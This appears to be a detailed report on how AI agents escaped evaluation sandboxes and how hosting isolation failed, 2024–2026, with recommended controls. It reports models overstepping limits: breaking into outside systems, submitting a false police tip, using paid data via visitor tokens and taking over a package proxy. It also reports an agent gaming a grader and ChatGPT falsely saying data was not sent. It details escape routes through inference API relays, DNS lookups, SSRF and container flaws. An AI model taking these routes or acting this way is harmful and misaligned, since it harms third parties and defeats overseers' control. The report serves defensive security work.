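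| Validation | Have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved | Mythos 5 would probably have found the less obvious route during the trial |
| Scope | State the permitted targets, actions and network limits in the prompt | Opus 4.7 assumed that any reachable system was a fair target |
| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves its scope | The intrusions could have ended within minutes |

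In its rule on scope, Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas a claim becomes false and may lead the model to misread everything it finds there.

Confirming that a task is solvable would have helped where the practice target was unreachable from the start, but not in January, when the model broke a working target partway through. The published practices do not include a reliable way to end a task, which that model tried eight times to find. They also do not specify who verifies the isolation. If the evaluator does it alone, the developer is relying on its partner's word, as Anthropic did with Irregular.

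Live monitoring would probably have caught most of this behaviour. In Anthropic's tests on the incidents, its new blocking monitors detected the behaviour reliably, and the cyber classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the PyPI case. Network traffic is better evidence because it shows a connection to a public address however the model's reasoning describes that address.

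### Suspending live access in October

The August rules concerned hacking tests. On 9 October Anthropic reported that its models had also misused real websites during other evaluations and internal work, and it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the cases. Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and used those commands to finish its calculation. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Mythos 5 twice obtained data that government agencies charge for by using access tokens that their websites give to every visitor's browser.

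The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip from an invented witness. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, and the police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

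Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins, and the damage seems to have been small. But they are harder to prevent with a network rule, because the models were supposed to be on the web. An allowlist that included the police site would have let the false tip through, and so would a monitor that flagged only connections to unexpected addresses. The tools needed to let the model read pages while stopping it from sending anything.

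According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, internet access will stay off until Anthropic can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. For now, it has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. In the company's tests, the updated blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better test would use tasks and websites that the tools' developers have not seen.

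## Offline sandboxes and the inference API

Anthropic's August rules for outside evaluators allow a test environment to connect only to the model's API. Many evaluations that count as offline keep this connection. In August 2026 Prime Intellect, which makes open tools for training and testing AI models, reported that a model had used the API connection to read a public website from a sandbox without web access.

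### Why one connection stays open

An agent program that runs inside the sandbox, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, must call the inference API from there to get each command. Evaluators can instead run the agent program outside and pass only commands and results in and out, so the sandbox needs no network. But ready-made agent programs are built to run on the machine that holds the files. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, a package for the Inspect harness, therefore places Claude Code and Codex inside the sandbox and passes their model calls back to Inspect.

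Offline sandboxes usually reach the inference API through a relay. Prime Intellect's *Architecture* describes the one in verifiers, the company's library for building training and test environments. The agent program contacts an interception server, which forwards each request to the real API and returns the response. Evaluators can then record the exchange as it happens and remove search results that give away an answer, while the firewall blocks every other address. But the relay also accepts requests that the agent program did not write, and any command the model runs in the sandbox can send one.

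An inference API can give an agent in an offline sandbox a route to the internet. A request can include the web address of a file or picture, which the provider then downloads. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge*, the documentation for Inspect's relay, warns that web search, web fetching, code execution and remote tool servers run at the model provider, so an agent that uses them reaches the network from outside the sandbox. Settings that switch off the internet often do not cover this. UK AISI's *SWE-bench* documents Inspect's version of a benchmark in which models repair real bugs from public software projects. Its internet option is off by default but controls only the sandbox's access, so a model with provider-run web tools could still find the official repairs on GitHub.

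### One run that succeeded

Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* describes a task that was meant to be impossible. The company was building synchronous monitors, which are models that watch a run in progress and can stop it, and it wanted a baseline in which every model failed. It took a small software project with a code word in a text file, reset the project to a point before the file existed, deleted the later history and switched off web access. It then prompted the model to recover the exact word using whatever was available in the environment, and to keep investigating until it had concrete evidence.

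Prime Intellect tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Kimi K3 at several reasoning levels. One run, by Sol Pro at the maximum level, submitted the right word.

About 40 steps into that run, the model tried several addresses from the sandbox, including GitHub and the Python package registry, but only the relay responded. The model wrote its own requests to the API, rather than using the web search tool in agent programs such as Codex, and used other copies of itself as search assistants. It used the provider's web search to identify the GitHub account that owned the project. It then asked the API to read a GitHub page as if the page were an attached file, and OpenAI's servers downloaded it. The model found the right project in the same way, read the code word and submitted it.

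The requests carried the agent program's relay key, and the relay forwarded them because they were valid. At the firewall, the run looked like ordinary model traffic.

Prime Intellect calls the action itself benign because reading public pages is a normal feature of OpenAI's API. It also checked its run records and found no sign that the models had reached anything beyond the intended public resources. That seems a fair judgement of this run, but the same access could do more harm in a test of hacking skill, as OpenAI's agents showed in July by running programs through screenshot services. If a benchmark's solutions are public, a model can spoil the score just by reading them.

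The word "universal" in the title is too strong, because the route works only if the sandbox can connect to the API and the API can fetch content. If the agent program runs outside a sandbox that has no network, code inside the sandbox can't reach the API. Prime Intellect also doesn't report how many runs it did, so its one success doesn't show how often a model would find the route.

Even when the agent program runs outside the sandbox, the harness has to handle addresses that the model writes with care. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect reports that the harness used to download pictures from any host that a Mistral model named in its output. Since 6 October it has recorded such addresses as text.

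### Inference servers inside the evaluator's network

When a commercial API downloads a file, the request comes from the provider's network. Many organisations instead run models on their own servers, especially for training, with software such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA's TensorRT LLM and Dynamo. These programs imitate the commercial APIs so that agent programs work with both, including the ability to fetch pictures and other media from an address in the request. The download then starts inside the organisation's own network, where the inference server can often contact machines that the sandbox cannot, such as databases, administrative interfaces and the cloud's metadata service. If code in the sandbox can make the server contact them, the feature is an SSRF flaw like the one in OpenAI's package proxy.

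This problem was public before the experiment. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025) describes it in vLLM, whose media loader did not adequately restrict which hosts a user could name. vLLM confined local files to one permitted folder, but this did not restrict network addresses, according to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. The entry describes the risk as much greater in systems such as llm-d, where many containers serve a model together and communicate over the network.

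vLLM has an allowlist for media hosts, and it has needed repair. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) explains that vLLM used two different parsers to interpret an address when restricting the host. They read some addresses differently, so a request could pass the check and still go to a forbidden host. OpenAI's package proxy had a similar fault in how it stored images. Corgea, a code-security company, reports another vLLM flaw, rated medium, in a part of the program that fetches addresses without the check that protects the media loader.

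A check inside the application protects only the code that calls it, and programmers keep adding code that fetches remote data. Blocking the server's outbound connections at the network level covers all of that code. An inference server needs few outbound connections once it has loaded the model, because clients connect to it.

Prime Intellect recommends hardening inference servers that only internal training runs use, as well as the public servers that operators naturally harden first. OpenAI's experience supports this, since its agents first attacked the package proxy during training runs.

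### Repairs and their defaults

Prime Intellect disclosed the vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers. Before publishing, it also warned several evaluation organisations, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Only some of the fixes require evaluators to do more than update the software.

| Software | Version with the repair | What it does | On by default? |
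|---|---|---|---|
| verifiers | 0.3.1 | Applies the environment's allowlist or blocklist to the provider's web search and to files given by address | Takes effect where the environment has such a list |
| Inspect | 0.3.255, extended in 0.3.260 | Refuses the provider's networked tools and any file given by address | Yes; the evaluation must grant the tools |
| Inspect SWE | 0.2.70 | Similar to Inspect | Probably, since it uses Inspect's relay |
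| TensorRT LLM | 1.3.0rc15 | Switches off remote fetching | Yes |
| NVIDIA Dynamo | 1.4.0 | Switches off remote fetching | Yes |
| SGLang | 0.5.18 | Offers an allowlist of media hosts | No |
| vLLM | 0.11.0 | Offers an allowlist of media hosts | No |

Prime Intellect says the developers have since fixed all the vulnerable frameworks. In SGLang and vLLM, the fix lets the operator write an allowlist, but a server that is updated without one can still fetch from any address. The developers kept this default because ordinary applications routinely send pictures by address and would break without it. An evaluation server doesn't need the feature, because a client can put the picture's data in the request itself, as Inspect's relay now requires.

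vLLM users also need a newer version than the table suggests, because GitLab published the parser flaw in January 2026, after the allowlist already existed.

Inspect also needed two rounds of repair. Version 0.3.255, released on 9 August, stopped agents from using the provider's web search, code execution and remote tool servers without permission. It also stopped them from making Inspect fetch a web address or read a file on the evaluator's machine by naming it in image or document content. Reading those files is a separate danger from internet access, and it resembles the flaw that exposed the passwords of Hugging Face's dataset workers. According to the changelog, though, the relay kept forwarding some file inputs given as web addresses or host paths until version 0.3.260, released on 21 August. Prime Intellect names only 0.3.255 as the repaired version, but the successful run used a file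 input of this kind, so evaluators should probably treat 0.3.260 as the minimum.

A later release of Inspect fixed a related fault in the same relay. By calling the relay directly, an agent could run tools on the evaluator's machine without the approval they needed before each use. As in Prime Intellect's experiment, the designers had expected requests to come from the agent program.

Brown's *verifiers 0.4.1* (2026), the library's package page, dates the repair in verifiers to 24 August. The repaired version's rules cover both the sandbox's own traffic and what the provider fetches for it, so an evaluator no longer has to set rules for each separately. The relay removes blocked addresses before it forwards a request.

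If a provider adds a new feature that fetches from the web, a relay that filters out only the known ones will pass on requests that use it. Providers could solve this more reliably by issuing API keys that permit only text generation.

Old versions may also remain in use for some time. Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026) dates that release to 19 November, but researchers often keep the version they started with so that new scores stay comparable with old ones. Anyone who reproduces an earlier result with the original software can reintroduce the open route.

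### Name lookups as a leftover channel

An environment can block web traffic and still allow DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. A lookup for an unfamiliar name passes between servers until it reaches one controlled by the name's owner, who sees the name and sends back an answer. A program that can look up names of its choice can therefore exchange small amounts of data with someone outside. Two managed products for running AI-written code left this channel open.

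Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertised the Sandbox mode of AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for AI agents, as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) shows that code there could still look up public domain names, and that this was enough for an outsider to control the environment interactively. Each session ran in a micro-VM, which BeyondTrust praises as strong isolation, but a micro-VM does not block lookups that the network permits. The possible damage depended on the access rights the customer had given the interpreter. A default role in AWS's starter kit could read all of the customer's S3 files and stored secrets. BeyondTrust demonstrated the theft with invented data in its own account and does not report any real attack.

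AWS took seven and a half months to close the channel after BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but then withdrew it because of unspecified "other factors". In December it decided to leave the flaw unfixed and change the documentation, which now describes "limited external network access". It still rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the channel on 15 April.

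AWS replied publicly that the service was working as expected. It said that Sandbox mode gives access to S3, that programs need name lookups to find S3, and that customers who want complete isolation can use another mode that runs inside their own private network. But a program that uses one storage service doesn't need to look up every name on the internet, and AWS's eventual fix suggests that it could allow the S3 lookups without allowing the rest. Customers who chose Sandbox mode before the documentation changed had also relied on a false promise.

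OpenAI had the same gap in the environment where ChatGPT runs code to analyse users' files, which it described as unable to make direct outbound requests. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) reports that the environment blocked web connections but allowed domain name lookups. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, built a customised ChatGPT that posed as a doctor. When a test user uploaded laboratory results, it sent the patient's name and the medical assessment to the researchers' server through these lookups. ChatGPT showed no warning, and when the user asked, it said the data had not been sent anywhere. The researchers think the model did not treat the lookups as an outside transfer because it assumed that the environment could not send data out.

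Check Point reported the flaw to OpenAI, which replied that it had already found the underlying problem. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. Neither company's date of discovery is public, so the length of the exposure is unknown.

In January, Willison (2026) reported in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that ChatGPT's environment had two other permitted routes. It blocked ordinary web requests from code, but package managers could use internal package proxies, and a separate, privileged tool could download selected public files.

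### What "no internet access" should mean

Benchmark authors usually call a sandbox offline if its code can't open a connection to a website. Prime Intellect's sandbox and ChatGPT's both met that definition. A more useful definition is that nothing the code can reach will contact an outside address for it. A sandbox with no network, controlled by an agent program outside it, can meet this definition. A sandbox that contains the agent program meets it only if the relay or the inference API blocks searches, file fetches and networked tools, and the code can't look up outside domain names.

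Some harnesses already have more exact network settings than "offline". Harbor is a framework for running agents on benchmark tasks, and its *Network Policy* documentation defines a public mode, a no-network mode and an allowlist mode in which an empty list blocks everything. It also lists which hosting products support each mode. On Modal, for instance, the no-network mode works only for tasks with a single container. If a benchmark names its mode and hosting product, readers can check its network restrictions. But, as with OpenAI's package proxy, an allowlist does not show what a permitted host will fetch for a client.

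A benchmark's description should name every service that the sandbox can reach, including the inference API and any package proxy, and state what each may fetch. It should also give the harness version and say whether the provider's tools were enabled. Before a run, evaluators can test whether the environment is offline by setting up their own web page and domain name, then trying to reach them from inside the sandbox through each permitted service. Any visit or lookup they record shows that the environment is not offline. For older results, a relay's stored requests can show whether a model asked the provider to search or fetch. Without those records, an author can claim only that the sandbox had no direct internet access.

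## Judge0, Replicate and Hugging Face in 2024: when the host's isolation failed

When OpenAI's agents took over a customer's container at Modal in July 2026, Modal's isolation kept them away from its other customers. Two years earlier, researchers testing three other services that run strangers' code had found flaws in the services' isolation. A user of Judge0 could take over the machine it ran on, and a customer of Replicate or Hugging Face could reach systems that held other customers' data. The researchers told the developers about the flaws. Neither group reported an attack that used them, although an intruder did get into part of Hugging Face in spring 2024.

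### Judge0's default settings

Judge0 is an open-source service that runs submitted code and returns the result. Teaching sites, recruiters and programming contests use it to run code from people, much as a submission server runs code from models. Tanto Security, which found the flaws, counted more than 300 self-hosted copies on the public internet. The Hacker News (2024) credits the discovery to Daniel Cooper, who tested his attacks on his own installation.

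Judge0's web server checks each submission and stores it in a database. A worker program then runs the submission in a sandbox built from the same Linux features as Docker containers. The worker also runs in a container, which should have confined any submission that escaped the sandbox. But the sandboxing tool needs parts of the host that ordinary containers cannot use, so Judge0 ran the worker's container in privileged mode. A privileged container can attach the host's disk and write to it, so anyone who escaped the sandbox could probably take over the machine.

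One of the three flaws, CVE-2024-29021, came from the default configuration, which let submissions request network access and then contact Judge0's own database. Every installation started with the same database password, which anyone could read in the public configuration file. A comment there told administrators to set their own, but the setup instructions did not mention this, so Cooper assumed that many had kept the default. The worker did not recheck submissions it read from the database, because the web server had already checked them. Cooper added a command to a queued submission, and the worker ran the command outside the sandbox.

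OSV's *CVE-2024-29021* (2024) classes the Judge0 flaw as server-side request forgery (SSRF) caused by an unsafe default and rates it 9.0 out of 10. Judge0's own public server had network access switched off, so the attack would not have worked there. Changing the database password would have helped less because, as Cooper points out, attackers could use submissions to guess it. Separating the sandbox's network from the database would have blocked the attack whatever the password was.

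### Three patches in five days

The other two flaws involved symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, and did not depend on the network or the password. Before running a submission, the worker wrote a short script into the submission's directory from outside the sandbox, with root rights. If the user had already put a link there under the script's name, the worker followed the link and overwrote whatever it pointed to. Cooper used this to replace a program that the worker ran, which gave him control of the worker. He had to set some options along with the source code, which Judge0's users can commonly do. OSV's *CVE-2024-28185* (2024) gives this flaw the maximum score of 10.

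Cooper reported it on 4 March 2024, and Judge0's developer, Herman Zvonimir Došilović, patched it two days later. The patch ran the application under an account with fewer rights, so that it could no longer overwrite important files. But the worker still followed links, including when it ran a command that changed a file's owner. Cooper found that he could use this command to make the worker's new account the owner of a protected file, and then overwrite the file as before. OSV's *CVE-2024-28189* (2024) notes that this second flaw does little harm alone but defeats the first patch. Došilović fixed it on 9 March and a further bypass on 10 March.

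Version 1.13.1, released on 18 April, fixed all three numbered flaws. Tanto Security published working exploit code 11 days later, which gave administrators of self-hosted copies little time to update. When Cooper wrote about the flaws, the worker could still write to files outside the sandbox. He had raised this with Došilović, who preferred to avoid major changes unless they were necessary. Cooper could not find another way to exploit it, but he thought that other ways probably existed. A worker that did not follow links in a user's directory would have closed all of these routes, and an unprivileged container would have limited the damage from any others.

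### The request queue at Replicate

Replicate runs AI models that customers upload in containers. A container holds the model and its software, so it can include any program. The cloud-security company Wiz uploaded a container that ran Wiz's own commands, and reported its findings to Replicate in January 2024.

Replicate had prepared for hostile models. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the model's container was not privileged and had no account on the cluster. Each model took its instructions from a separate program, the director, which Replicate trusted to contact its internal systems. But the model and the director ran in the same Kubernetes pod, a group of containers that share a network by default. The model's container also had enough network privileges to read the director's traffic and insert its own.

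The director sent unencrypted traffic to Redis, a database that Replicate used to queue customers' requests and the models' answers. Wiz could not find the Redis password but did not need it, because it could insert commands into a connection the director had already opened. Wiz redirected a request from a second account of its own, received both the prompt and the answer, and showed that it could change the answer. An attacker could have done the same to other customers' requests and perhaps queried their private models.

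*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, on Replicate's blog (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), explains that the company knew it had to encrypt this traffic but thought the network isolation gave it more time. It had missed that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after Wiz advised it, Replicate removed the network privileges from all model containers. Since 20 February it has encrypted all internal traffic from the models' pods. Replicate found no evidence that anyone other than Wiz had known of the flaw or exploited it.

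Either repair would have stopped Wiz's first attack, but customers still shared the queue. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how two Wiz researchers later reached it by another route. They used a flaw in NVIDIA's software to get from their container to the host, where they found the Redis password. If Replicate had given each host a password that gave access only to requests for its own models, the second attack would have exposed far fewer customers.

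### Hugging Face's cluster and registry

In April 2024 Wiz published similar findings about Hugging Face, which also runs uploaded models so that visitors can try them. Many of these models were stored in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads the file. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones, but still ran them if a user asked. Wiz uploaded a modified copy of a small language model and requested an answer from it, which ran Wiz's code in a Kubernetes cluster shared with other customers.

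The cluster was the first shared component. From inside the container, Wiz queried the metadata service and obtained the identity of the machine running the container. It exchanged that identity for a token with the machine's rights in the cluster, then read secrets that it could have used to move further. Wiz describes the open metadata service as a common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, and recommends a setting that stops containers from reaching it.

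The second shared component was the internal container registry behind Hugging Face Spaces. Wiz found that users' running applications were well confined, but Hugging Face built them in a different environment that could connect to the registry. Any build could read and overwrite every image there, so an attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered version. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries and limiting who could reach them.

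Hugging Face announced that it had resolved all issues related to the exploit, but did not list the changes. It had recently started using Wiz's products, so both companies had a commercial interest in presenting the outcome well. Hugging Face kept accepting pickle files because much of the field still used them. To reduce the risk, it relied on scanning, warnings and Safetensors, a safer format it promotes. It also strengthened the isolation of the areas that run models.

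In July 2026, Hugging Face's dataset workers could still reach the metadata service, so the company may have fixed the service Wiz tested without checking its other clusters for the same setting.

### The Spaces secrets

In its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, which BTW Media dates to 31 May 2024, Hugging Face reported that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week. It suspected that the intruder had read some of the passwords and keys that users store with their applications there. The company revoked access tokens among them, notified their owners, hired outside forensic specialists, and reported the incident to law enforcement and data-protection authorities.

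Hugging Face did not say how the intruder got in or how many users were affected, so there is no evidence either way about a connection with Wiz's findings. The company moved the secrets into a key-management service and said it would replace its older access tokens, which allowed either reading or writing everywhere, with ones that had narrower rights. It also said it had improved its detection of leaked tokens, but OpenAI's agents still found leaked tokens on the site in 2026.

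### Flaws in the software that starts containers

Most of Wiz's 2024 findings came from networks and credentials that the two hosts had misconfigured. Even a host that configures these well depends on the software that starts its containers, and researchers found serious flaws in that software too.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, widely used by companies that host models, gives containers access to GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. It runs on the host with high privileges while handling files from the customer's image, so a mistake in it can give the customer control of the host. In CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked all the file paths it was going to mount, then mounted them one by one. Mounting the first could change where the second led, so a malicious image could gain access to the host's whole disk.

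Ben-Sasson and Riancho used this flaw at Replicate. They also tried it at Paperspace, the GPU service of the cloud company DigitalOcean, where the host held Kubernetes credentials that could list more than 700 machines. According to their slides, these credentials could be used to reach customers' secrets, source code and models. Both companies worked with Wiz on repairs.

Wiz demonstrated a second flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. A privileged helper program took some of its settings from the customer's image, so the image could make it load the customer's own code. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 in *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* identifies managed services that run customers' containers on shared GPUs as most at risk, since each customer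 chooses an image.

The next flaws were in runc, the program that Docker and most Kubernetes installations use to start containers. On 5 November 2025, runc maintainer Sarai announced three flaws that each allowed a full escape to the host (*runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, 2025). While preparing a container, runc covers up sensitive kernel files and writes some settings. An attacker who swapped files at the right moment could make runc expose a kernel file for writing or write its settings to the wrong one. Sarai had already publicly discussed the general method behind one of the three, and was still working on a more thorough defence when someone reported the flaw. At least two other programs that start containers, crun and youki, had similar flaws.

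| Flaw | Software | What an attacker must control | Version with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | The container image | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | The container image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881 | runc | An image or build file with custom mounts (extra files or folders attached to the container) | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
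| CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") | Linux kernel | An ordinary program in a container | An updated kernel |

Sources disagree on which version of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, contains the fix. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists 25.3.1 as the fixed version, while Wiz lists it as affected. Administrators can instead check that the toolkit itself is at version 1.17.8 or later.

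The third column matters for evaluations because, in a benchmark such as CyberGym, the evaluator supplies the image and the model only runs commands inside it, so the NVIDIA and runc flaws would not normally help the model. They could help if the evaluator uses images from strangers or lets an agent build its own. OpenAI's agents came close to this when they stored the substitute CyberGym image on the package proxy.

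For two of the runc flaws, Sarai recommends running the container's programs without root privileges, or mapping root inside the container to an ordinary account on the host. The usual Linux access-control modules, AppArmor and SELinux, do not protect reliably, because the third flaw lets an attacker bypass them. The maintainers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without such a mapping inherently insecure and do not treat escapes from one as security bugs.

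Copy Fail, a vulnerability from 2026, requires the least access. It lets an unprivileged program change a few bytes in the kernel's in-memory copies of files. All containers on a host share those copies, so one tenant can alter a program that another tenant is about to run. Checks of stored files miss the change because the file on disk stays the same. According to DEV Community, the discoverers confirmed the flaw on at least four major distributions, including Ubuntu 24.04 and Amazon Linux 2023.

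The sources on Copy Fail and the 2025 flaws describe research rather than attacks on hosting companies, but attackers do use published kernel flaws, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July 2026.

### Whether hosts have moved to stronger isolation

Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told TechTarget that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants, partly because they are easy to misconfigure. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise hosts to add virtual machines or gVisor, a program that runs between a container and the host's kernel.

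Some companies that rent out sandboxes have done this. E2B and the web-hosting company Vercel run customers' code in micro-VMs, as AWS does in its code interpreter for AI agents. E2B says Copy Fail did not affect its service because every sandbox has its own kernel and its own in-memory copies of files. E2B is describing its own product, but the reasoning is sound, since a program that corrupts the memory of its own micro-VM does not change the memory of any other.

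The older model hosts have changed less, as far as their public statements show. The repairs that Replicate and Hugging Face described in 2024 tightened their container set-ups but kept the containers. In July 2026, Hugging Face was still opening strangers' datasets in containers on a production cluster, and the break-in through them is the clearest real case of cross-tenant access that year.

A micro-VM would not have prevented most of what Wiz found in 2024. If Replicate had put a whole pod inside one, the model would still have shared a network with the director. Wiz reached Hugging Face's metadata service and image registry over the network, which code in a virtual machine can also do. Stronger isolation protects against flaws like Copy Fail, but Replicate and Hugging Face needed to limit what the isolated code could contact.

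Micro-VMs can fail too. In August 2026 Vercel offered rewards from a pool of $1 million to anyone who could break its sandbox. On 3 October its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed that a researcher, Paulos Yibelo, had found a zero-day in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Yibelo says the flaw let an attacker escape a virtual machine and gain root on its host. On a host with many customers, the attacker could then reach all of their sandboxes, but the published accounts do not mention access to any customer's data.

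According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), on 5 October Vercel had not published a CVE number, the affected kernel versions or details of a patch. Vercel and E2B both run their micro-VMs on Firecracker, which relies on KVM. Other hosts may therefore have the same flaw, but they cannot tell until they know whether it requires a particular processor, a kernel setting or administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

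## The misconfigurations the cases share

In most of the intrusions and research findings since 2024, ordinary settings let code escape the sandbox, and several of those settings recur across cases. The KVM flaw that Vercel confirmed in October 2026 is an exception, because it was a fault in the layer that all of Vercel's isolation depends on.

| Case | Way in | Missing control | Boundary that held | Credentials exposed | Who noticed, and after how long |
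|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package proxy, 2026 | Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Limit on the proxy's own outbound traffic | Firewall against direct connections from sandboxes | Shared login, signing key, 956 stored secrets | OpenAI's monitoring, 11 days after the July escape |
| CyberGym server on Modal, 2026 | Endpoint that ran anyone's code | Login, outbound limit | Modal's isolation between customers | A CyberGym key; others unknown | Hugging Face, about 4 days |
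| Hugging Face's dataset workers, 2026 | Uploaded datasets | Workers without secrets | Main database, published packages | Worker's passwords, 136 cluster keys | Hugging Face's alerts, about 2 days |
| Irregular's practice networks, 2026 | Open internet connection | Test that the network was closed | The sandbox itself, which no model had to break | Outside companies' credentials | Anthropic, from old transcripts, up to 7 months |
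| AISI's practice networks, 2026 | Internet access granted on purpose | Limit on destinations | Virtual machines around the agents | None reported | AISI's general monitoring, 3 days |
| Prime Intellect's offline test, 2026 | Web features of the inference API | Filter on the relay | Firewall around the sandbox | None beyond the relay key | Prime Intellect, in its own experiment |
| Judge0, 2024 | Submissions that could contact its database | Separate network for submissions | None | Default database password | An outside researcher; age of the flaw unknown |
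| Replicate, 2024 | Uploaded model container | Separate network for the model | Container's boundary with the host, at first | An open database connection | Wiz; age unknown |
| Hugging Face's model service, 2024 | Uploaded model file | Block on the metadata service | Isolation between running Spaces | Cluster secrets | Wiz; age unknown |

Hugging Face and AISI found out within days because they were monitoring their own systems. The models in Irregular's networks instead harmed outside companies, two of which had not noticed either. OpenAI saw that something was wrong before it recognised its own part. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, counts roughly ten days between the agents' escape and OpenAI attributing the attack to its own testing. By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI.

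### Nine recurring faults

The agents operated from an execution endpoint at Modal that had no authentication. Developers easily leave such endpoints in place because they expect only their own harness to connect.

Open egress let models out of Irregular's practice networks, and the Modal container had it too. An outbound rule that is too loose can last for months because nothing breaks, whereas one that is too strict stops a package from installing, and somebody fixes it the same day.

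OpenAI gave many runs the same package-server credential, and Hugging Face used one connector credential for several clusters. OpenAI removed its shared login, but the rebuilt server also needed to refuse requests made without a credential. On 9 July, that server issued agents anonymous access tokens valid for a year, according to the event log in OpenAI's technical report. The agents' later attempts to become administrators failed.

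Hugging Face's workers kept secrets where untrusted code runs, storing passwords in the environment of a program that opened strangers' files. OpenAI's own cluster had a similar fault. On 19 July, agents took tokens for the company's automated build system from the disk of a worker machine they had compromised.

Wiz in 2024 and OpenAI's agents in 2026 both used a reachable metadata service at Hugging Face. HiddenLayer, a security company that analysed files the agents had left in public, found that the agents had reached root on a host by three independent routes. Blocking the metadata service would have removed some of the credentials the agents started from, whereas closing one route to root would have left the other two.

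OpenAI's package proxy and the director program that shared a network with Replicate's models were both supporting services trusted by default. Scoring tools fall into the same category. In one training task OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library and could send test inputs to a hidden copy of the original. A flaw in the set-up let the agent write files where the original was stored. The agent copied the original into its answer, and the training process rewarded it.

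On 19 July, agents gained control of one of OpenAI's host machines through an unpatched flaw in its shared kernel. OpenAI calls the flaw recent but does not say how long a fix had been available. Patching a kernel normally requires restarting the machine, which interrupts whatever is running on it, so operators have a reason to delay.

Anthropic and Irregular assumed isolation without testing it. Others seem to do the same, judging by TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder. It examines the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project from March 2026 that scores 26 products on seven layers of defence. The project offers a program for testing a real sandbox, but nearly all its scores come from reading documentation. Customers of AWS's Sandbox mode had also relied on documentation. The executive also tried to score OpenAI's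 test environment from public statements and mostly could not.

The last fault is that people see an alert but do not escalate it. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June, and Hugging Face's alerts did not bring anyone in over a weekend. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate already knowing the details of the attack.

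### Who could have made the repair

Judge0 and Replicate had flaws in their platforms, which their developers could fix for everyone who used the hosted service. JFrog and Artifactory also had platform flaws that developers could fix, but each company running its own copy has to install the update. The problem on the Modal server was a customer's setting, which only the customer could change. Irregular's network was open because of a misunderstanding between partners, so the partners had to agree on which of them checks the connection.

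Prime Intellect's model used an API feature that worked as designed, since the API is meant to fetch files by address. Such cases are awkward to fix because nobody has made an obvious error. The developers of vLLM and SGLang left the behaviour in place, as AWS did for a while. AISI's open network, by contrast, was a deliberate decision.

Many companies rely on scanners that compare installed software with lists of published vulnerabilities. Such a scanner could find an old copy of Judge0 or an outdated kernel, but not an endpoint that its owner opened on purpose, because the lists would have no entry for it.

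### Why rare faults turn up at scale

A tester who spends an afternoon trying to escape a sandbox may well miss a gap that only one attempt in a thousand would find. If n independent runs each find the gap with probability p, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, that chance is roughly 70% for 1,200 runs, about the number of agents on OpenAI's message board, and over 99% for 5,000 runs. The 0.1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the figure for a real sandbox.

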